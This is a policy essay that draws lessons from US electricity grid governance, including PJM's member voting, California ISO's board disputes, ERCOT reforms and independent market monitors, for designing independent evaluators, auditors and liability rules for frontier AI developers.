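Suppose an evaluator approves a model, the developer releases it, and it then helps someone do $1 billion of damage. The victims could try to recover their losses from the developer, the evaluator or the government that licensed the evaluator.

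The evaluator is a poor choice to bear large damages claims. At $600,000 for a basic audit, it would have to do more than 1,600 audits to bring in $1 billion. An evaluator facing such claims could buy insurance, if anyone would sell it, or reject every model it had the slightest doubt about. An evaluator protected from them would still need a reason to be careful. It could lose its licence, as the July FRONTIER text proposed, and pay limited damages if it was negligent.

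Victims may not be able to sue the government. American law generally bars claims over a federal agency's discretionary decisions, and a decision that a model is safe enough would probably count as one. UK AISI is also part of a government department, as Dunton noted in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). If government evaluators did the testing, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, victims might be able to sue only the developer.

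The developer should normally stay liable after approval, because it knows the most about the model, earns the profit and can change the product. If approval protected it from lawsuits, it would have a reason to pass the test and stop looking for problems. One objection is that a developer that stays liable would gain nothing by volunteering for an evaluation. This is a serious problem for voluntary schemes such as Ball's, which offers legal protection as the reward, but it does not arise if evaluation is compulsory.

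An exception seems fair for harm caused by obeying an order. If a regulator told the developer to remove a safeguard and the removal caused the harm, the developer should not be liable. The dissenting Texas justices proposed a similar test for ERCOT when they asked who had controlled the conduct. Under that test, a general approval would not protect the developer, because the regulator would not have chosen how the developer built the model.

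Decisions to stop a model need different treatment. The Task Force recommended that operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines be protected from lawsuits and retaliation. An operator who had blacked out Cleveland at 3:50 pm would have faced thousands of angry customers and could never have proved that the cut saved New York. An AI evaluator that delayed a release for 30 days might likewise cost the developer $82 million without being able to prove that the delay prevented an accident. If the developer could sue over that loss but nobody could sue over a careless approval, the evaluator would have a strong reason to approve. Protecting good-faith orders to stop, within rules agreed beforehand, would correct this. The Texas ruling goes much further by protecting ERCOT's prices and forecasts as well as its emergency orders.

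Even a liable developer may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Few companies could cover $100 billion, and the public would bear the rest of the cost. After the 2021 storm, some Texas companies defaulted on their electricity bills, and lawmakers authorised $800 million from the state's reserves to help cover the shortfall.

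## Control of the independent body by the companies it oversees

An independent operator can also fail gradually, by coming to serve the companies it oversees. Economists call this capture. It does not require bribery, and it may be enough for the companies to decide who runs the operator or which of its rules can change.

PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Nobody on its board may work for a power company, but power companies and other users of the grid elect the board and can block some of its most important proposals. In July 2026 FERC threatened to redesign this arrangement.

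### Who elects PJM's board

PJM has two tiers of governance, a board and a Members Committee. The board has nine voting members and a president who has no vote. According to PJM's comments to FERC (PJM, 2026), its rules restrict board members' financial interests and bar anyone from joining the board within two years of being a director, officer or employee of a PJM member. The Members Committee, which represents the companies and organisations that use the grid, elects the nine voting board members for staggered three-year terms. The candidates are nominated by an eight-person committee on which state governments have no vote.

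The two-year rule stops a company from moving one of its managers straight onto the board, but board members still depend on the companies as a group, which decide every three years whether a member keeps the job.

Members vote in five sectors: transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors, end-use customers and other suppliers, such as power traders. Each sector's score is the share of its votes in favour, from 0 to 1. A proposal passes if the five scores add up to more than 3.335, which is about two-thirds of the maximum of 5.

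Suppose everyone in three sectors votes yes, along with 15 percent of the voters in each of the other two. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 3.30, so the proposal fails. With 17 percent in each of those two sectors, the total would be 3.34 and the proposal would pass. Two sectors can therefore block any proposal if at least five in six voters in each oppose it.

The score can differ widely from a simple vote count, because other suppliers make up two-thirds of the voting members but have only a fifth of the weight. In a vote of 300 members, 200 would be in that sector. If all 200 vote yes and the other four sectors each split evenly, the proposal has 250 supporters but scores 3.0 and fails. If the 200 vote no and everyone else votes yes, it scores 4.0 and passes with only 100 supporters.

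Routine matters pass easily, but contentious ones often fail. In March 2026, a senior committee that uses the same scoring endorsed PJM's target for reserve capacity with a score of 4.281, according to PJM's minutes (2026). By contrast, RTO Insider's *PJM Members Committee (MC)* reports that none of 20 proposals to rework the capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in future years, won the members' support in 2023. When members considered how to supply data centres in 2026, they endorsed one of 13 proposals for buying extra power and none of 11 for interrupting the centres' service during shortages, according to Advanced Energy United, a trade association.

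Blumsack (2026), in *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network*, reviews several studies of these votes. The studies found that owners of plants and lines tend to vote together on the most contentious issues, as do distributors and end-use customers. The owners have blocked changes that might have made capacity cheaper, and the distributors and customers have blocked changes that might have made it more expensive.

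Some legal scholars argue that the voting system favours the established companies that designed it. Blumsack replies that the voting records do not show any one group consistently winning. Both could be right, because if the rules are hard to change, those who profit from them have an advantage even when each side blocks the other equally often. The records also cover only proposals that reached a vote, and about 60 percent of eligible members never voted in 13 years.

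### Who can ask FERC to change a rule

The members' votes matter most where PJM legally needs their consent. Whether it does depends on filing rights, which determine who can ask FERC to change a rule and how much they have to prove. *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) explains the two routes for such a request under the Federal Power Act.

Under section 205, whoever holds the filing right proposes a new rule and has to show that it is just and reasonable. FERC must generally accept a rule that meets this test, even if the commissioners would prefer a different one. It can reject or suspend the proposal but usually can't substitute its own version. PJM says it would get an answer within 60 days.

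Under section 206, anyone can ask FERC to act, and FERC can also open a case itself. Whoever brings the case must first prove that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable. If they succeed, FERC chooses the replacement.

Suppose rules A, B and C would all be reasonable, and A is in force. A company with the section 205 right can replace A with B. A state that prefers C cannot get it under section 206, because it cannot show that A is unreasonable. Only the holder of the section 205 right can therefore replace one reasonable rule with another.

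At PJM, the holder of the right depends on which document contains the rule.

| Document | What it covers | Who can propose a change under section 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | Terms of transmission service and the capacity market | PJM, after consulting members and transmission owners |
| Reliability Assurance Agreement | Suppliers' obligations to have enough capacity | PJM |
| Operating Agreement | The energy market, regional planning, members' votes and board elections | PJM, but only if the Members Committee approves |
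| Rules on transmission rates | How owners design their rates and recover their costs | Transmission owners |

This division reflects how PJM got its powers. A federal appeals court explained in *American Municipal Power, Inc. v. FERC* that PJM has only the authority over the grid that the owners of the lines granted it. Members can also protect their voting powers, because those powers are in the Operating Agreement, which PJM needs their approval to change under section 205.

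PJM's board has acted without the members' agreement where it holds the filing right. PJM lists a dozen proposals that it filed under section 205 on the board's own authority between June 2022 and June 2026, including limits on capacity prices. It filed one of them after a process in which none of twelve competing proposals won enough support.

PJM has a harder time changing a rule that is in the Operating Agreement. In February 2019, a plan to change how PJM priced reserve power had broad support in a lower committee, but end-use customers and distributors defeated it in the Members Committee. PJM took the plan to FERC under section 206 the next month. FERC (2026) was still issuing orders in the case in February 2026. The members' vote did not cause all of that delay, since an appeals court had found a legal mistake and returned the case to FERC.

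### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

PJM's capacity auction for 2024/25 set a price of $28.92 per megawatt-day. The next year's price was more than nine times as high, at $269.92, and the price for 2026/27 reached $329.17. Demand from new data centres was part of the reason. Customers' bills rose, and governors who had paid little attention to PJM's elections began to take an interest in them.

In 2025 PJM's members declined to give two sitting board members another term. Nine governors (2025) wrote to PJM about the vacancies in July and said they would create a formal group of governors to deal with PJM. The members elected Robert Ethier and Le Xie to the board in September. By then governors were threatening to pull their states out of PJM unless the states got a role in running it, according to Calpine Solutions' *September 2025 Regulatory Bulletin* (2025). States have no formal authority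 in PJM, unlike in the other grid operators that cover several states.

FERC called a conference on 23 July 2026, where participants complained that PJM's members could effectively fire its board members (Howland, 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*). FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, gave PJM and its members until the end of September to agree on credible reforms. She said FERC would otherwise use "the full extent of our legal authority" to impose them (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026, *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction*).

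In August, PJM's management published a plan that would let PJM file changes to the energy market and regional planning with FERC under section 205 without the members' approval. Members would still vote, but only to advise the board. Board members would serve a single nine-year term, so they would not need the members' votes again. States could also send FERC their own proposal on capacity if enough states and a majority of the members supported it. Only 52 companies answered PJM's survey about such reforms, and they agreed on little.

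FERC's mediators held confidential talks in September, and on 30 September the members considered three plans: a revised plan from management, one from the states' consumer advocates and one from a group of members. Power Play NJ (2026), a campaigning newsletter that opposed the member group's plan, compares the three in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator*.

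| Question | PJM management | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Are members' votes binding? | No, under the August plan | Yes, and in lower committees too |
| How long do board members serve? | Nine years in the August plan, then four with renomination | Four years, with renomination |
| How many state seats on the nominating committee? | Two, plus an independent appointee | One |
| What does a state proposal on capacity need to reach FERC? | Support from most state regulators, covering at least eight states and 66% of demand | Two-thirds support from the members as well |

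Management's revised plan would have let the board hold back a state proposal only for reliability reasons, subject to FERC's review. The consumer advocates wanted no veto over state proposals. The members approved only their own plan.

That plan gave the states representation on the nominating committee, which they had lacked before. But state regulators and governors objected that the members would "retain and even expand power for themselves", according to a letter that Altenburg quotes. They pointed to the members' new filing rights over capacity and a new steering committee that the members would control. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator, said that the members had voted themselves a veto after FERC had asked them to strengthen PJM's independence.

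FERC did not act immediately when its deadline passed. On 2 November the campaign group Consumers for Better Grid was still urging it, in *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026), to reject the members' plan. As of 11 November, FERC's timeline of the case listed nothing after the August notice that began the mediation. FERC seems to have issued no order on PJM's governance by early December.

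### The members' defence

The members can argue that those who bear the cost of a bad rule should have a say in it, and that members know the system better than a part-time board does. If the board misjudges how to price reserves, a generator may have to close a plant and a distributor may have to raise its customers' bills, but the board loses nothing. Some members accept part of the criticism. ODEC (2026), a cooperative that belongs to PJM, supported state representation on the nominating committee and, where practical, public board meetings, but opposed giving states formal votes or their own filing rights.

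An earlier dispute gives this defence some support. In 2024 PJM and the transmission owners proposed moving the rules for regional planning out of the Operating Agreement, so that PJM could change them without the members' approval. The Members Committee "soundly rejected" the idea, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court. PJM and the owners took it to FERC anyway. The Citizens Utility Board (2024) and other consumer advocates protested that PJM wanted to be free to disregard its members' votes, and that the owners wanted strong legal protection for their own local planning.

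FERC rejected the package because it thought the changes would give the utilities too much influence over planning and weaken PJM's independence, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Utilities Challenge FERC Decision Blocking PJM Transmission Planning Changes*. The appeals court upheld FERC's decision in June 2026 (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal*). A board that escapes its members' control by making a deal with the largest members may not be more independent. In this case, the members and the consumer advocates were on the same side.

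But the argument from cost also applies to households, who pay for the grid and have little say. The states' consumer advocates share one of the five sectors with large industrial customers, so the advocates have at most a fifth of the voting weight. The members' expertise is a reason to listen to them, but it does not follow that their votes should bind the board. MISO treats its members' votes as advice, and California's operator consults its stakeholders without a formal vote.

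PJM could also keep binding votes but lower the threshold for passing a proposal. New York's operator requires 58 percent for most proposals, and New England's requires 60 percent for market rules. Blumsack says research has not found the same kind of stalemate there, and that the lower thresholds may be part of the reason. If PJM's threshold had been 3.0, the 2019 plan for reserve prices would have passed.

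### What FERC could order

*FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* (Peskoe, 2026) argues that FERC already has the legal authority to change who holds filing rights at PJM and to alter the nominating committee. Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, has long criticised the utilities' influence. *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicates Control* (Peskoe, 2024) argues that regional operators' rules tend to favour established companies because the operators' governance has hardly changed in 25 years. Peskoe still thought independent control of transmission was indispensable.

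Another article in Utility Dive takes a narrower view of the law, based on an older case in which Massachusetts ordered a utility to file a proposal under section 205. FERC rejected the proposal because that section covers changes that a utility itself wants, and a court agreed. The article concludes that FERC should refuse state proposals even if PJM and the utilities agree to pass them on. If that were right, it would cast doubt on the filing rights that MISO and the Southwest Power Pool already share with states.

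The 2002 ruling that let utilities leave PJM without FERC's approval also held that FERC could not make them give up their section 205 rights. FERC might have more freedom to change the members' veto, since many members are not utilities and hold the veto only under an agreement that FERC approved. But FERC would probably have to prove under section 206 that the current arrangement is unjust or unreasonable, and then defend its decision in court.

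This legal difficulty is a good reason to settle the governance of an AI oversight body before developers acquire rights in it. Congress could from the start give the regulator the power to change the body's rules. It would be much harder to take a veto away from companies that had used it for 25 years.

### How a developer could influence its auditor

No single company can dismiss PJM's board, a protection that many AI auditors would lack. Most of the IVO proposals would let each developer choose and pay its own verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw.

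PJM's members also disagree with one another. Members that sell power want high prices and those that buy it want low ones, so each side watches the other. AI developers would mostly want the same thing from an auditor, a quick and cheap approval. A careful developer might want strict audits for its competitors, but probably not for itself. If developers captured an AI auditor, there might therefore be no visible deadlock, and outsiders would have less reason to suspect the capture.

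A developer could benefit from choosing its auditor even if every auditor were honest. Suppose five licensed auditors differ in how much risk they will accept, and four would reject a particular model. A developer that knows their reputations will hire the fifth. If a regulator picked the auditor at random, the model would have a one-in-five chance of passing. If the developer chose one auditor and the regulator assigned another, as ARI proposes, the model would fail, because the second auditor would be one of the four.

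After choosing an auditor, a developer can still influence it because it pays the auditor's fees. An auditor with three equally large clients loses a third of its income if one leaves. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many organisations that assess AI models are small enough to depend on such contracts. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

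Staff can have divided loyalties too. Waiting periods are one remedy, but they make hiring harder where experienced testers are scarce. Even PJM, which can recruit from a much larger industry, told FERC that it would support dropping its two-year rule to attract more candidates for its board.

### Licensing, pooled funding, assignment and insurance

Licensing lets a government keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors and remove those that approve dangerous models, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors. They would have a reason to prefer the most lenient auditor that met the minimum standard, and other auditors would lose business unless they became more lenient too. The regulator could stop this only if it could tell a lenient audit from a good one, which would mean repeating some of the tests itself.

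Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers no longer pay their auditors directly. Leading AI companies would instead put about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the auditors. At the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie used in 2025, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool money may otherwise face antitrust problems.

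The fund itself could become dependent on the companies that pay into it. Suppose one company spends $100 billion and four others spend $20 billion each. The largest would pay $50 million of the fund's $90 million, so its departure would cost the fund more than half its income. Even without a vote on the board, it could influence the fund by threatening to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This would be convenient, but it would let the companies help design the body that chooses their auditors.

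A regulator or a fund, rather than the developer, could pick the auditor, perhaps partly at random, and replace it after a few years. Koivula and Tlaie propose such rotation, which Britain already requires for the auditors of listed companies. But an assigned auditor may know little about the model, and each replacement needs new security arrangements and time to learn. Auditors that receive work automatically also have less reason to do it well. A regulator could deal with this by assigning more work to auditors that find problems others missed, after checking that the problems are real.

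Liability insurance works differently, because the organisation judging the risk would lose money if it were wrong. AI Frontiers proposes making such insurance compulsory. An insurer would examine a developer before setting its premium, charge more if the safeguards were weak, and perhaps refuse to cover it. This has an old precedent in Germany, where more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, medical devices and much else.

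Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and one explosion did not cause hundreds of others. The worst AI accidents may be neither as frequent nor as isolated. Koivula and Tlaie warn that such risks are global and affect many people at once, which makes them hard to insure. An insurer could also collect premiums for years on a risk it had misjudged before paying a claim.

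A policy's payout limit also gives the insurer less reason than society has to pay for safety. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's insurance pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer. At the prices Brundage and colleagues forecast, the insurer might pay for a basic audit but is unlikely to pay for the most thorough kind.

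Insurance also depends on liability law. If victims cannot prove that a model caused their losses, the insurer will not have to pay and has little reason to look for the danger. Insurance therefore suits moderate and fairly frequent harms, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's records, better than catastrophes. Even for moderate harms, the developer would choose its insurer, and a law would have to stop it from buying a policy that excluded the most likely accidents.

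For the catastrophic risks, a compulsory levy combined with assigned auditors looks more promising, with licensing to set a minimum standard. Developers would then try to influence the body that spends the levy and assigns the auditors. PJM's experience suggests giving the people who run that body one long, non-renewable term, so that they never need the developers' votes to keep their jobs. Developers should be able to comment on the body's rules and publish their objections, but the body should not need their consent to change the rules.

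## Control of the independent body by governments, and who watches it

If developers do not choose the people who run an oversight body, a government usually does. But governments have their own interests. They want low bills before an election, they buy electricity and AI, and they may want their own country's companies to win. In 2001, California transferred control of its grid operator from the industry to the governor, and a federal regulator spent the next three years trying to reverse the change.

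### California's governor appoints the board

The 1996 law that set up the California ISO gave seats on its board to eleven classes of "stakeholders", groups with an interest in the electricity market. According to Sentelle (2004), in *California Independent System Operator Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, FERC approved most of the plan but rejected a requirement that board members live in California and refused to give a state oversight board a permanent role in governing the operator.

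In 2000, as prices soared and generators withheld power, FERC, the governor, the legislature and the operator separately concluded that the board had to change, but they disagreed about who should choose the new one. FERC proposed seven members, picked from candidates found by an independent search firm. In January 2001 the legislature instead created a five-member board and let Governor Gray Davis appoint every member.

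That same month Davis authorised a state agency, the Department of Water Resources, to buy electricity, and it soon became a major buyer in the market that his appointees ran. If the state bought 5,000 megawatts in a given hour, a decision by the operator that lowered the price by $10 per megawatt-hour would save the state $50,000 at the generators' expense. California could now use the operator to reduce what it paid for electricity, much as Otter Tail had used its control of the lines to protect its sales.

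FERC (2002) concluded that a state-controlled board could not run the lines without discrimination, and ordered California to replace it with a board chosen by the search-firm method. Davis's appointees voted to ignore the order, according to Fox News.

### Why FERC could not replace the board

A federal appeals court sided with California in June 2004. FERC had argued that the way a utility chooses its board is a "practice" affecting rates, which section 206 of the Federal Power Act allows it to correct. Sentelle, writing for the court, disagreed. The words around "practice" all concern prices and terms of service, so he read the section as covering only practices that affect rates directly or are closely related to them. He added that if section 206 covered boards, Congress would not have needed another section giving FERC limited power over directors' conflicts of interest. He also reasoned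 that if FERC could replace this board, it could replace the board of an ordinary company such as Duke Energy.

The court did not decide whether the board had favoured the state. It noted that FERC could refuse to recognise the California ISO as an independent operator, but FERC's lawyer had told the judges that this would be too drastic. Since FERC was unwilling to use this remedy and could not lawfully use the other, it had little leverage over a governor. In May 2005, after voters had removed Davis in a recall election, the California ISO itself asked FERC to accept a selection process with a search firm and stakeholder involvement.

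The ruling also casts some doubt on Peskoe's view that FERC could change PJM's nominating committee, because rules about who nominates a board are close to what the court said FERC could not regulate.

### California gives up some control

It is hard to persuade utilities in other states to trade under the rules of a board that one governor appoints. Earlier attempts to give the California ISO independent regional governance failed, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes. A new attempt succeeded in September 2025, when the legislature passed Assembly Bill 825 by 34 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly (LexBlog, 2025), and the governor signed it.

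According to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the law lets the California ISO and the utilities whose lines it runs use voluntary markets governed by an independent regional organisation. California keeps control of balancing the grid, reliability, transmission planning and ensuring enough generating capacity, according to National Law Review's *California's Bold Move Toward a Unified Western Grid* (2025). These are the functions the state would be blamed for if they failed. The transfer to the regional organisation can begin in January 2028 at the earliest, and only if certain conditions are met.

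The new body is the Regional Organization for Western Energy (ROWE). California ISO's *ROWE and CAISO announce conceptual framework for independent regional market governance*, published on 1 December 2026, proposes giving ROWE sole authority over the regional market rules, including the decision to file a change with FERC under section 205. PJM's board has that power over its own energy market only if its members agree.

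ROWE would still depend on the California ISO for computer systems, administrative services and expertise in market design. Two days later, the California ISO's *ISO announces organizational changes in support of independent markets governance* described a new division, due in early 2027, to run the western markets. Its head will report to the California ISO's chief operating officer, and the California ISO will consult ROWE on the appointment. ROWE may make the final decision on a rule, but California ISO employees will probably have written the analysis it relies on. An AI standards body that borrowed its analysts from a government department would be in a similar position.

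Competition may have encouraged California to give up control of its market. Bonneville, the federal agency that sells power from dams in the Pacific Northwest, had been planning to join a rival market run by the Southwest Power Pool. Howland (2026), in *Bonneville eyes switch to CAISO’s EDAM from Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+*, reports that Bonneville would consider California's market instead if certain conditions on governance were met. A large customer can go elsewhere, which gives it bargaining power that FERC never had over a politically controlled body.

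Less control by a governor could mean more control by utilities. In *A New Energy Governance Structure Is Coming to Western U.S. Markets*, Riedl (2026) observes that nearly all regional operators give utilities' views far more weight than anyone else's. ROWE has not yet begun governing, so it is too early to say whether it will avoid this.

### Texas and the case for political control

Texas moved in the opposite direction after the 2021 outage. ERCOT had been a membership organisation, and companies in the Texas market held some of its board seats. Many Texans were angry to learn that several board members lived in other states, and those members resigned soon after the storm.

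A law passed that year, Senate Bill 2, removed the industry's seats. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state House now each appoint one member of a committee that chooses eight board members with the help of an outside search firm. The eight must live in Texas and may not have a financial stake in its electricity market. The law also required the state's utility commission to approve ERCOT's rules before they took effect. FERC had struck down a similar residency rule in California, but it does not regulate ERCOT's rates, because the Texas grid has few connections to other states.

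Having three politicians choose the committee is better than having one governor choose the board, but only slightly better when all three belong to the same party, as they did in 2021.

The best argument for this kind of control is that voters blame elected officials for blackouts and high bills, whoever runs the grid. Davis lost his job partly over an electricity crisis in a market whose prices FERC regulated. Governors of PJM states faced customers angry about auctions in which the governors had no vote. It seems unfair, and probably unwise, to make officials answer for decisions they cannot influence. Some of the decisions are also political. An engineer can estimate how much a stronger grid would cost and how many blackouts it would prevent, but has no special authority to decide how much people should pay for it.

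Elections, however, give officials little reason to prepare for rare disasters. Suppose protecting power plants against extreme cold costs customers $200 million a year, and a storm that would otherwise do $10 billion of damage arrives about once in 20 years. The protection is worth buying because it prevents an average of $500 million of damage a year. But a governor has only about a 19 percent chance of seeing such a storm in a four-year term, and without one, voters blame the governor for higher bills and give no credit for the protection. An official who delays a popular AI model to prevent an accident that may never happen faces the same problem, and voters have nothing like weather records to help them judge the risk.

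Politicians have a good claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but a much weaker claim to influence what a test or an investigation finds. American grid operators have had to work out how to protect testing and investigation from influence, because each operator has a market monitor that is supposed to criticise it.

### The monitor who worked for PJM

A market monitor watches for companies that abuse the market and for flaws in the operator's rules. PJM's monitor, the economist Joseph Bowring, was originally a PJM employee. On 5 April 2007 he told a FERC conference that "we have not been permitted to be independent" (transcript quoted in *Pulling An Inside Job*, in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly). He said PJM's managers saw him first as an employee who had a duty to follow orders.

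Consumer advocates, cooperatives and state regulators filed complaints with FERC that month. The state regulators asked FERC to revoke PJM's status as a regional operator, the drastic remedy the court had pointed to in 2004, if FERC found it had no power to order anything milder. FERC demanded documents from both sides and received more than 2,700 pages. It went through the allegations one by one in its *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007).

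| Bowring's allegation | PJM's reply, or what the documents showed |
|---|---|
| PJM's chief operating officer ordered him to cut a section of his 2005 annual report, which found that one of PJM's markets lacked the structure for competition | Her e-mail asked him to work through colleagues' doubts about his method; the analysis stayed, but he replaced the conclusion with a promise of a later recommendation |
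| Managers targeted two of his staff for transfer, to weaken his unit | One told PJM's personnel department that he had not felt intimidated; both still spent 30 percent of their time on monitoring |
| PJM planned to put another department in charge of his database | PJM had not adopted the plan, and said he would keep his access |
| PJM stopped him from doing an analysis that New Jersey's regulator had requested | The rules did not entitle him to do it |

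FERC found that PJM had broken no rule. It noted that Bowring had declined to make a formal accusation, although he had called one of PJM's actions a violation in an e-mail that January. The state regulators objected that FERC gave too much weight to his opinion, which was a reasonable objection because he still worked for the company he would have been accusing. PJM also won several points only because the rules defined the monitor's duties so narrowly that managers could take a committee away from him or refuse him a lawyer's advice without breaking them.

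But FERC also found that the tension between PJM's managers and the monitor could compromise his work, and that he should report only to the board. *PJM's Monitoring Unit Remains Independent* (Coe, 2007) reports that an outside review that November found the unit running smoothly despite some friction. These findings are compatible, because a monitor can do good work under a hostile manager for a while and customers can still have good reason to wonder what he left out.

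### A separate firm, and how far it may look

PJM and the complainants agreed on a settlement in December 2007, and FERC approved it the following March. Bowring formed a company, Monitoring Analytics, which PJM hired as its monitor. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) sets out the terms. The first contract ran for six years, with three-year renewals. Nobody may preview, change or delay the monitor's findings, and its annual report goes to FERC, state regulators, PJM's managers and PJM's members at the same time. PJM cannot end the contract until FERC has agreed that PJM has good reason and has approved a way of choosing a successor, and the successor has been chosen.

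The firm's first annual budget was about $9.3 million, or around 2 cents per megawatt-hour at the volumes PJM handled a few years later, compared with Greenfield and Kwoka's figure of 54 cents for a full system operator. PJM collects the money from customers through a separate charge, and PJM's board still reviews the budget. The monitor can recommend changes but cannot order PJM to do anything, so its mistakes do not directly put the grid at risk.

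The arrangement has lasted. PJM's *Market Monitoring Services Agreement* (2024) revised the contract but kept the same firm. That could mean the protection works, or that it makes a monitor nearly impossible to replace, which would be a problem if the monitor were bad at the job.

Operators have since tried to limit what their monitors may do. PJM argued that its monitor could complain to FERC about PJM only in certain circumstances. FERC disagreed, holding that the monitor has the same right to complain under section 206 as anyone else, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019).

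A bigger dispute began at MISO, whose monitor is the firm Potomac Economics. In December 2024 MISO approved new transmission lines costing about $22 billion. Potomac said MISO had overstated the need for the lines and their benefits. In May 2025 MISO asked FERC to rule that transmission planning was outside the monitor's job. According to S&P Global, MISO's supporters also wanted FERC to find that MISO did not have to pay for what it called "unsolicited" work.

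Utilities that own lines in the region, including Ameren, Duke and Entergy, supported MISO, while state regulators and consumer advocates supported the monitor. FERC ruled for the monitor in July 2025, Utility Dive reported, because MISO's own rules let the monitor examine anything MISO does that affects the markets. Mark Christie, FERC's chairman at the time, wrote that in his 17 years as a state regulator he had seen special interests try to get PJM's monitor "muzzled or fired". State regulators and consumer advocates had consistently defended PJM's monitor.

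The ruling was a limited victory for Potomac. Another FERC commissioner, David Rosner, wrote that the monitor should stick to analysing the results of MISO's planning, and that the ruling did not create an independent monitor for transmission. FERC had considered requiring such monitors nationally but had failed to agree. The ruling only prevents MISO from stopping Potomac from making its calculations, and neither opinion decides whether Potomac was right about the $22 billion.

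### Washington's AI evaluator

The US government's main tester of AI models began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the Commerce Department in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused its mission more on helping American industry. The administration could do this without a vote in Congress because no law had created the institute. In California, Governor Gray Davis had needed the legislature to pass a law before he could replace the grid operator's board.

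Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that CAISI works through voluntary agreements, concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She argues that it is not independent of the industry, however rigorous its tests may be. CAISI needs the developers' consent to see their models. It is not independent of the White House either, because it needs the administration's goodwill to exist.

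The testing did not necessarily get worse under the new name. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. But when the White House considered vetting models before release that month, it discussed having the National Security Agency and other security officials oversee the reviews. If an administration can choose who evaluates models, it can also replace an evaluator whose results it dislikes.

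The federal government also has a stake in the outcome, as California did when it bought power. The government uses AI models itself, and its stated policy is to achieve global dominance in AI. A president might press an evaluator to pass a model that would help in a race with China, or to fail one from a company that had criticised the administration. The second risk gets less attention, but ARI says the government blocks models on unpublished criteria, which could let it punish a company without anyone being able to prove it.

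Several of the 2026 proposals would give CAISI much more power, for example by letting it license private verifiers or limit how fast capabilities grow. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three main bills in Congress would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. A law would at least make CAISI harder to rename or abolish, but it would also make control of CAISI more valuable to the president.

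### Protecting an evaluator from politicians

The grid's experience suggests five safeguards, and shows where each one gives way.

| Safeguard | Example from the grid | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Six-year first contract for PJM's monitor | A legislature abolishes the post, as California's did in 2001 |
| Protection from removal | PJM needs FERC's consent to end the contract | The body that must consent comes under pressure too |
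| Published findings | Everyone gets the monitor's annual report at once | Nobody has to act on it |
| Secure funding | A separate charge on PJM's customers | The operator disputes which work it must pay for |
| Review by a second body | FERC's rulings for monitors in 2019 and 2025 | The second body lacks the power to act, as FERC did in 2004 |

The number of terms that end under one president matters more than the length of each term. FERC has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, so a president can normally appoint a majority within three years. On a board of nine with nine-year terms, one ending each year, a president would make four appointments in one presidential term and would need to win re-election to make the fifth, which gives a majority.

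In the United States, laws that protect officials from dismissal are vulnerable in court if those officials make binding decisions. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. A contract like PJM's with Monitoring Analytics might hold up better, because Monitoring Analytics is a private firm that only reports and recommends. For AI, this favours splitting the work between an official whom voters can hold responsible, at least indirectly, and testers whom that official cannot fire. The official would decide whether to block a model, and the testers would publish what they found. The official could still release a model that had failed its tests, but the public would be able to see that it had failed.

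Secrecy is the easiest way around that, because some findings about a dangerous model should stay secret and an embarrassed government could classify the rest. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security labels spread unless they are defined at the start. They propose three levels: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They would let a small group with security clearance use intelligence to improve the tests, but would not let the government write the tests. I would also apply the rule from PJM's settlement, so that nobody could preview or delay the public ratings.

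Funding for a government evaluator normally depends on a yearly vote in Congress, which lets politicians quietly punish it. A compulsory levy on developers would avoid that vote, but the law would also need to specify who decides what the evaluator may investigate. Otherwise, the evaluator could end up like Potomac, with a secure budget but a dispute over what that budget covers.

Foreign governments may also want some say. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards, and they would reserve seats for allied governments. Other western states similarly objected to an electricity market run by California's appointees, and California gave way only after more than 20 years and the emergence of a rival market.

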